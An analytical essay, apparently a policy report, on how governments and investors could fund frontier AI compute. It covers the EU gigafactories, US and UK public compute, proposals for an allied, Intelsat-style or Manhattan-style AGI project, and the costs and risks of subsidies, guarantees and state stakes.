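*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

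Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that small and middle powers can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and training costs are rising quickly. They note that losing access to frontier models could weaken a country's security, since the models are becoming important for defending computer networks. Small and middle powers can still control where models run, how people use them and what happens to the data. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining this control with guaranteed access to foreign models, open-weight models as a reserve, and computing shared between several countries.

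The gigafactories fit that more modest strategy fairly well. A foreign government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but it can't easily disable an open-weight model that Europeans run on their own machines. At full size, the seven sites would have about 70% of the computing that OpenAI used for inference at the end of 2025, assuming OpenAI split its chips evenly between research and inference. That could serve a great many users, although commercial customers will take much of the capacity. But the best open-weight models come from China, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the reserve is "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed".

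Most of the chips will be American. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for 29% of spending on a GB200 data centre. If Nvidia supplies the chips and earns the same share, its gross profit on a €30 billion programme will be about €8.7 billion, more than the EU's maximum contribution. An American export ban could stop the consortia from buying more chips or replacing old ones, though it could not remove those already in Europe.

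The Commission is securing supplies now and encouraging European alternatives for later. It has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia can get chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Part of the purchasing may go to European start-ups. EuroHPC JU expects each site to run European-controlled software within four years of opening, but it only encourages bidders to use European chips. The letters do not bind a future American government, so they reduce the risk of a shortage more than the risk of an export ban.

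### Who will rent the rest?

Governments will buy a minority of the capacity, so each consortium needs other customers. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt implies that a large site would cost about €1.1 billion a year at full size. Firm public purchases would cover 7% of that. If all the phase 2 money arrived and the site spent enough on equipment to qualify for it, the share would rise to about a third.

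Open Future doubts that Europeans will need so much computing of this kind. Bidders must show letters of intent or contracts from customers, but those customers can be based anywhere. Companies with enough demand to fill a site probably include the American cloud companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. European data centre owners already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because such contracts repay the investment faster.

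In a March 2026 letter, sent before the call opened, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia in which large non-European cloud companies hold "a dominant or controlling position". EuroHPC JU partly met this request. It requires a European coordinator, but it lets these cloud companies join and rent capacity because they can help a site open quickly and cover its costs. In return, bidders must present a plan with deadlines for winning more European customers.

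The arrangement could work if European demand grows as the contracts with American companies expire. If it doesn't, governments will have helped to build data centres for Amazon or Microsoft in Europe, although public users will still get the computing time their governments paid for.

Power costs make it harder to attract other customers on price. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. At Epoch AI's American price, a 150-megawatt site would spend about $89 million a year on electricity. Paying two or three times as much would add $89–177 million a year, or 7–14% of the site's yearly cost. Over five years the extra cost would be $440–890 million, compared with $460 million in firm public money for a large site.

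The EU's rules on energy efficiency reduce this cost only slightly, and EuroHPC JU leaves all running costs to the consortium. Electricity prices vary widely within Europe, so a site in Sweden, Finland or Portugal may face a much smaller extra cost than one in Germany. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, has agreed to help consortia turn their proposals into projects that banks will finance, and may lend some of the money itself. That would lower the cost of capital, which matters more than the price of electricity.

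The bidding process is also burdensome. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested in Sines but worried about bureaucracy. The tender document and its annexes run to more than 130 pages, and bidders must disclose, among other things, financial contributions of €4 million or more from any non-EU country over three years. Such checks help the EU find out who controls a consortium. Musk's company, however, did not have to wait for a competition, and it built Colossus 1 in less time than the 18 months that EuroHPC JU allows after a contract is signed.

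### Public compute in the United States and Britain

The American programme for researchers is much smaller than the country's private spending. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing, data and training. That averages about $430 million a year, close to what the EU has firmly committed to gigafactories. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than 100 times that yearly average.

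Congress did not provide that sum. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, started a pilot in January 2024 that relied partly on donations. Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals to run a permanent operations centre, with up to $35 million available. Donations cost taxpayers little, but the companies decide how much to give and for how long.

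Britain buys machines outright. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, and British researchers can apply to use it for free. Public ownership guarantees that the whole machine serves them, but the government must pay to replace it, and government plans can change quickly. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million.

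The British government's 2025 plan is to expand the research network that includes Isambard-AI about 20-fold by 2030, to 420 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). By the measure that gives Isambard-AI 21 exaflops, this equals about 109,000 H100s, slightly more than the minimum for one large European gigafactory. The network would grow about 1.8-fold a year, while the leading private machines in Pilz and colleagues' data grew 2.7-fold a year, so Britain could meet its target and still fall further behind them.

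## Proposals for a publicly funded AGI project

The European gigafactories would rent out computing time to many users. Other proposals would have governments pay for a single project that tries to build AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), describes one such project in detail and forecasts its cost. The paper is dated September 2024 and was posted in July 2025, so its forecasts can now be compared with two years of spending.

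### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership, in which governments and companies both put in money and the companies do much of the work. The United States would lead it. Partners could include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with Nvidia, TSMC, the large cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

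His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Allies that paid more received more of the technology, better access to subcontracts and an earlier place in the queue for aircraft.

The partnership would begin with a pilot. Because customers order each generation of chips well in advance, the partnership would commit to buying the next one, build a cluster and train one frontier model. Governments would then decide on each larger cluster separately, every one to two years. If the project did well, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps exclusively. Private developers could join the project, build on its models or train smaller models of their own.

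Governments would probably borrow their share of the money. Including allies would spread the debt across several countries, which Belfield thinks lenders may prefer to one very large American bet. Companies and institutional investors would contribute because they expect a profit. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely, since buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The companies' valuations have risen since he wrote. A 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

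Allies would have little formal power. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could leave. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. Its ranks add up to 10, against 16 for each alternative, and a lower total is better. But feasibility should count for more than a seventh of the total, because a project that never starts has none of the other six qualities.

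### The cost forecast and 2026 spending

In Belfield's forecast, each generation of frontier model costs about ten times as much as the last, and a cluster costs about ten times as much as the training run it hosts. The figures are in 2023 dollars, and the cost of a run is amortised.

| Generation | Training run | Cluster | Size of cluster | Date of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | 2022 |
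| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100,000 H100s, 100 MW | 2025 |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 million H100s, 1 GW | 2028 |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million H100s, 3–8 GW | 2030 |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion | 100 million H100s, 100 GW | after 2030 |

Clusters have grown faster than Belfield projected. Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and an estimated cost of $35.8 billion, fits the GPT-6 row of Belfield's table, which did not expect a training run of that size until around 2028. OpenAI trained the actual GPT-6 at Abilene, which is nearly as large as Colossus 2.

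Training runs are harder to compare with Belfield's forecasts. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the least that Belfield expected for the GPT-5 generation. Nesov's guess for the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 is 1.5 × 10^27 operations, within Belfield's range for GPT-6. If that is right, the largest runs have grown about 2.7-fold a year since OpenAI finished training GPT-4. At that pace they would reach 2 × 10^29 operations, Belfield's figure for GPT-7, in early 2032 rather than 2030.

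His price for that generation still looks reasonable. Running 2 × 10^29 operations on H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $450 billion. If computing per dollar improved by 38% a year for five more years, the cost would fall to about $90 billion, or $45 billion at amortised cost.

The cost of a training run relative to that of a cluster has changed more. A run of the size Nesov assumes for Fable 5 costs about $340 million at amortised prices, roughly a hundredth of Abilene's estimated price. Developers use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers, so a government that budgeted for one cluster and one run would leave out most of the work. If final runs still make up a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer that spends $3.4 billion on a run needs about $34 billion of research compute, excluding staff pay.

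Belfield acknowledges that his proposal loses much of its motivation if better algorithms replace ever-larger training runs. Kaplan says algorithms have contributed most of the recent progress, which is evidence of such a shift, although research budgets have kept multiplying.

### CERN, Intelsat and Manhattan

Belfield's plan is a variant of what others call a "CERN for AI". European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone, and they share the cost and the machines. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to follow this model and spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is $16–23 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

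The comparison with CERN is weak on security. CERN's physicists can publish what they find, but a frontier model has military uses and a thief can copy it. An international AGI laboratory would have to protect its models while employing people from many countries.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite network from the 1960s. Countries and companies would buy shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, eight other founding countries 15% between them, and other investors 23%. The project would give the last 10% to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would pay companies to carry out training runs three to ten times larger than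 they would otherwise attempt.

Forethought, a research organisation, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. To reach that from $3.4 billion in January 2027, the cost would have to quadruple every year. Measured at rental prices, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year in the past, and at that rate the largest run would cost about $130 billion by the end of the decade. If the project did need $1 trillion and the paying shareholders covered it in proportion to their shares, the American government would owe about $578 billion, or about a twelfth of its total annual spending. That figure includes its part of the cost of the 10% of shares given away. The eight other founders would owe about $21 billion each on average.

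The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) proposed that the United States race to AGI on its own through a "Manhattan Project-like program". The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, listed this proposal first. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, so private developers would do most of the work. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a DX rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before all others.

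The commission did not say what the project would cost. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, about as much as the Abilene data centre. The commission's next annual report urged a national quantum programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

The nearest thing to a government AGI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, where AI can help with research in fields such as fusion and materials. The department is working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. An executive order can't provide new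 money, so the programme's size depends on what Congress grants each year.

### Shareholders instead of taxpayers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests raising the money on the stock market, an idea he calls "basically the status quo", with some changes. One or several companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Rival states could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would regulate the companies, and might subsidise them, but would promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes.

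To make that promise harder to break, a company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the machines stop if too many of those governments withhold approval.

Bostrom says the model "obviates the need for massive government funding" and would distribute the gains more equally than an American state project. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned all of AGI in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership today at 0.90–0.92. The difference is small, and most people in the world would own almost nothing either way. His stronger point is that the owners under his model would live in many countries and pay taxes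 there.

Anthropic's listing in November was a step towards this model, but it also showed that owning shares can bring little control. The founders and employees together can still outvote the trust that appoints most of the directors. The American government could also cut foreign shareholders off from the product, as its June order to Anthropic showed. Bostrom accepts that a host government may do this, but argues that rival states would have even more reason to build their own AGI if they could not own part of the American one.

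| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Several governments, companies and investors | American government, after consulting allies |
| CERN for AI | Member governments | Members jointly |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Governments and companies, by buying shares | Governments, with 52% of votes American |
| Manhattan-style programme | American taxpayers | American government |
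| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Company boards, under government regulation |

### Subsidy, guarantee, equity and ownership

A government can also support private projects without running one. A subsidy pays part of a company's costs and gives the state no claim on the profits. Under a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay lenders if the company can't. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. Under full ownership, the state bears all the costs, keeps all the gains and makes all the decisions.

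Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $8 billion is borrowed money and $2 billion comes from shareholders. The site turns out to be worth either $14 billion or $4 billion. Leaving out interest, the government's result would be:

| Form of support | If the site is worth $14 billion | If it is worth $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of $1 billion | –$1 billion | –$1 billion |
| Guarantee of the whole loan | 0 | –$4 billion |
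| Half of the shares, for $1 billion | +$2 billion | –$1 billion |
| Full ownership, for $10 billion | +$4 billion | –$6 billion |

If the chance of failure is 20%, the expected cost of the guarantee is $800 million, nearly as much as the subsidy, even though the guarantee appears free when the government signs it.

#### Tax breaks

The US tax system already subsidises data centres. In July 2025 Congress restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full price of new equipment from taxable profit at once. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the owner of $26 billion of servers and networking, enough for a one-gigawatt data centre, saves $5.5 billion of tax in the first year, compared with $1.1 billion under the ordinary five-year schedule. The owner pays more tax in later years, so the gain comes from having the money sooner. At 7% interest, that is worth about $600 million, as much as the site's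 electricity costs for a year.

State exemptions from sales tax are worth more, about $1.6 billion per gigawatt where the rate would otherwise be 6%. Deductions help only profitable companies, so a loss-making developer benefits only if its cloud company passes on some of the saving in lower rent.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a much larger subsidy, including an extension of the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. If the credit applied to the full cost of a site, as estimated by Epoch AI, it would be worth about $13 billion per gigawatt.

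#### The dispute over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025 Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. Lenders would accept lower interest and lend a larger share of the chips' price, because the government would cover part of their losses. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee and that the word "backstop" had confused the point.

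David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. It had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a separate matter.

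A government guarantee that lowered the interest on a $30 billion loan by two percentage points would have saved the borrower $600 million a year. OpenAI has since obtained a private guarantee from Nvidia instead, for the Ohio campus.

#### Government stakes in companies

The American government has become a shareholder in other industries. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists stakes of $8.9 billion in Intel, $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies, $874 million in seven semiconductor companies and $150 million in the chip equipment start-up xLight. Some are still letters of intent. The stakes total just under $12 billion, and none is in a frontier AI developer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government often took the shares in return for money it had first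 offered without ownership conditions.

Britain set up a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in its own AI start-ups and reduce its reliance on foreign AI. OpenAI spends more than that on compute each week.

The idea of a public stake in AI developers came partly from the industry. TechSpot (2026) reports that Altman raised it with Trump in 2025, and that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time transfer of 50% of the leading companies' shares to a public fund, which would have votes and board seats. Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026). Anthropic was reportedly not part of these conversations.

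By July the White House had published no details. The Financial Express describes several possible routes, including government seats on company boards, taxes on the industry and federal money in exchange for shares. Any company covered by Sanders's bill could challenge it as unconstitutional.

These plans would bring money to the public but wouldn't finance any research, since the companies would give their shares away. At the valuations mentioned above, 5% of both Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $98 billion, or $290 per American. Half of both would be worth about $2,900 per American.

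### The case for public money

Belfield's main financial argument is that AGI will cost more than private investors can pay. He wrote in 2024 that spending hundreds of billions on one cluster and training run would be "betting the company". Private spending has since risen sharply. Large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service cites forecasts of more than $1 trillion worldwide for 2026. SpaceX and Anthropic each sold more shares this year than any company had before them.

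Bostrom noted in 2025 that few private investors can supply hundreds of billions, but that this had not yet been a decisive limit. Stock market listings have since opened a larger source of money. Investors may still stop paying if revenue disappoints. A government worried about a crash could prepare to buy idle data centres after one, which would cost much less than financing them during a chip shortage.

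Public funding also has an economic justification where a company can't charge for the benefits of its work. The American economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created, while most of the rest went to consumers. AI developers have the same problem because competitors copy their methods within months.

But competition can also lead companies to invest too much. If a new model takes $5 billion of sales from a rival's almost equally good one, its developer counts the $5 billion as a gain, while customers gain only the small improvement. Companies may therefore spend too much on near-identical frontier models and too little on research that nobody can sell. This is a better argument for grants for university computing and open scientific tools than for a public frontier project.

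Companies may spend too little on safety, since people outside the company would suffer much of the damage from an accident or theft. Belfield cites a RAND Corporation scale of five security levels. Developers in 2024 had not reached level three, which is needed to stop organised criminals, and stopping a hostile state takes level four or five. Staff might have to undergo intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in small windowless rooms. That would slow research and drive people away, so no company wants to go first.

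Governments can solve this by imposing the same rules on every developer, without owning anything. They could also pay part of the cost. Belfield puts regulation first among the four institutions he proposes.

Supporters of a single project hope it would end the race between companies, so its managers could pause to deal with a safety problem. How long they could pause would depend on how close the nearest rival outside the project was. The best open models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the measure. Forethought thinks even a few months could be extremely valuable.

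However, a pause depends on a monopoly, which could be created without public money. In one version of Bostrom's model, the government lets a single listed company buy its competitors. Public funds would help mainly by paying companies to join a project they would otherwise oppose.

The last argument is that the public should control such a powerful technology and share in the profits. Ownership is one way to gain control, but Bostrom points out that the American government has great influence over defence companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them, because it is their main customer and regulates them closely. The June order to Anthropic did not require government ownership either.

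The government already takes 21% of profits through corporate tax. A 5% stake entitles it to 5% of what remains, or about 4% of pre-tax profit, which for the companies is like raising the tax rate to 25%. A 50% stake is like raising it to about 60%. A tax is easier to apply to every AI company, but shares give the government votes and can rise in value before there are any profits.

### Objections and replies

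Public money may replace private investment that would have happened anyway, in which case the government gets nothing extra. At present it would also be competing with investors for the same scarce chips. Nvidia's data centre sales in the October quarter would equip about 2.7 gigawatts of Vera Rubin sites. At that rate, a DX-rated order for one gigawatt would take up five weeks of production and one for ten gigawatts eleven months, while other customers waited.

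Forethought replies that governments could place firm orders years ahead, making it less risky for chipmakers to build more factories, and could speed up permits and power plant construction. This would add capacity only once the factories opened.

A national project could also make other states race harder. Belfield ranks the purely American version last on peacefulness for this reason. In his view, a rival that expects to lose can accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten action such as cyberattacks or a blockade. He thinks an allied project would frighten rivals less, because an American president could not easily use it for a surprise attack without the partners noticing. An alliance that includes Japan and Taiwan might not reassure China much. Forethought's proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely.

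The proposals also raise concerns about political power within a country. Belfield concedes that his plan might cut the number of frontier projects from about four to one, reduce variety in research and add bureaucracy. Courts and legislatures would have to supervise the project closely. Forethought would require a two-thirds vote to release a model and give the leaders of every founding country a switch that could turn off the data centres. Bostrom prefers to keep the company and the government separate, so that each can limit the other.

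State ownership can also weaken regulation. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* object that a government with shares in AI companies has a reason to regulate them less strictly. If the public fund held 5% of Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, a safety rule that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the fund $4.8 billion. Ma (2026) reports that Sacks also opposes government ownership, even though Trump, his former boss, favours a public stake.

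Governments also have a poor record of controlling the cost of large technical projects, and the F-35, Belfield's model, is a notorious example. The estimated cost of buying the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012, while the number planned fell from 2,866 to 2,457, so the estimated cost of each one roughly doubled. Most of the $400 billion that Belfield describes as the programme's initial research and development cost was for buying the aircraft.

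His answer is to commit money one stage at a time. If each stage costs ten times as much as the one before, a government that stopped before building a $100 billion cluster would have spent only about $11 billion on all the earlier ones. Stopping would be politically difficult, because by then contractors in many constituencies would depend on the project. Bostrom notes that defence companies deliberately spread their factories across important districts.

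The final objection is that taxpayers would carry the risk of an investment boom. The Congressional Research Service compares the current boom with the canal, railway and dot-com booms, which all ended in crashes. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. A government that owns part of a company finds it harder to let that company fail.

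Taxpayers are already exposed to some of this risk. Eight companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, so a crash would reduce pensions and tax revenue even if the government had not invested. Investors may also expect a rescue despite Sacks's promise, in which case the public is providing a free guarantee.

A government can at least charge for an explicit guarantee. In 1980 the American government guaranteed loans to the car maker Chrysler and took rights to buy its shares in return. Chrysler recovered, and the Treasury sold those rights for $311 million. Thirty years later the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011. Taxpayers lost almost all of the money.
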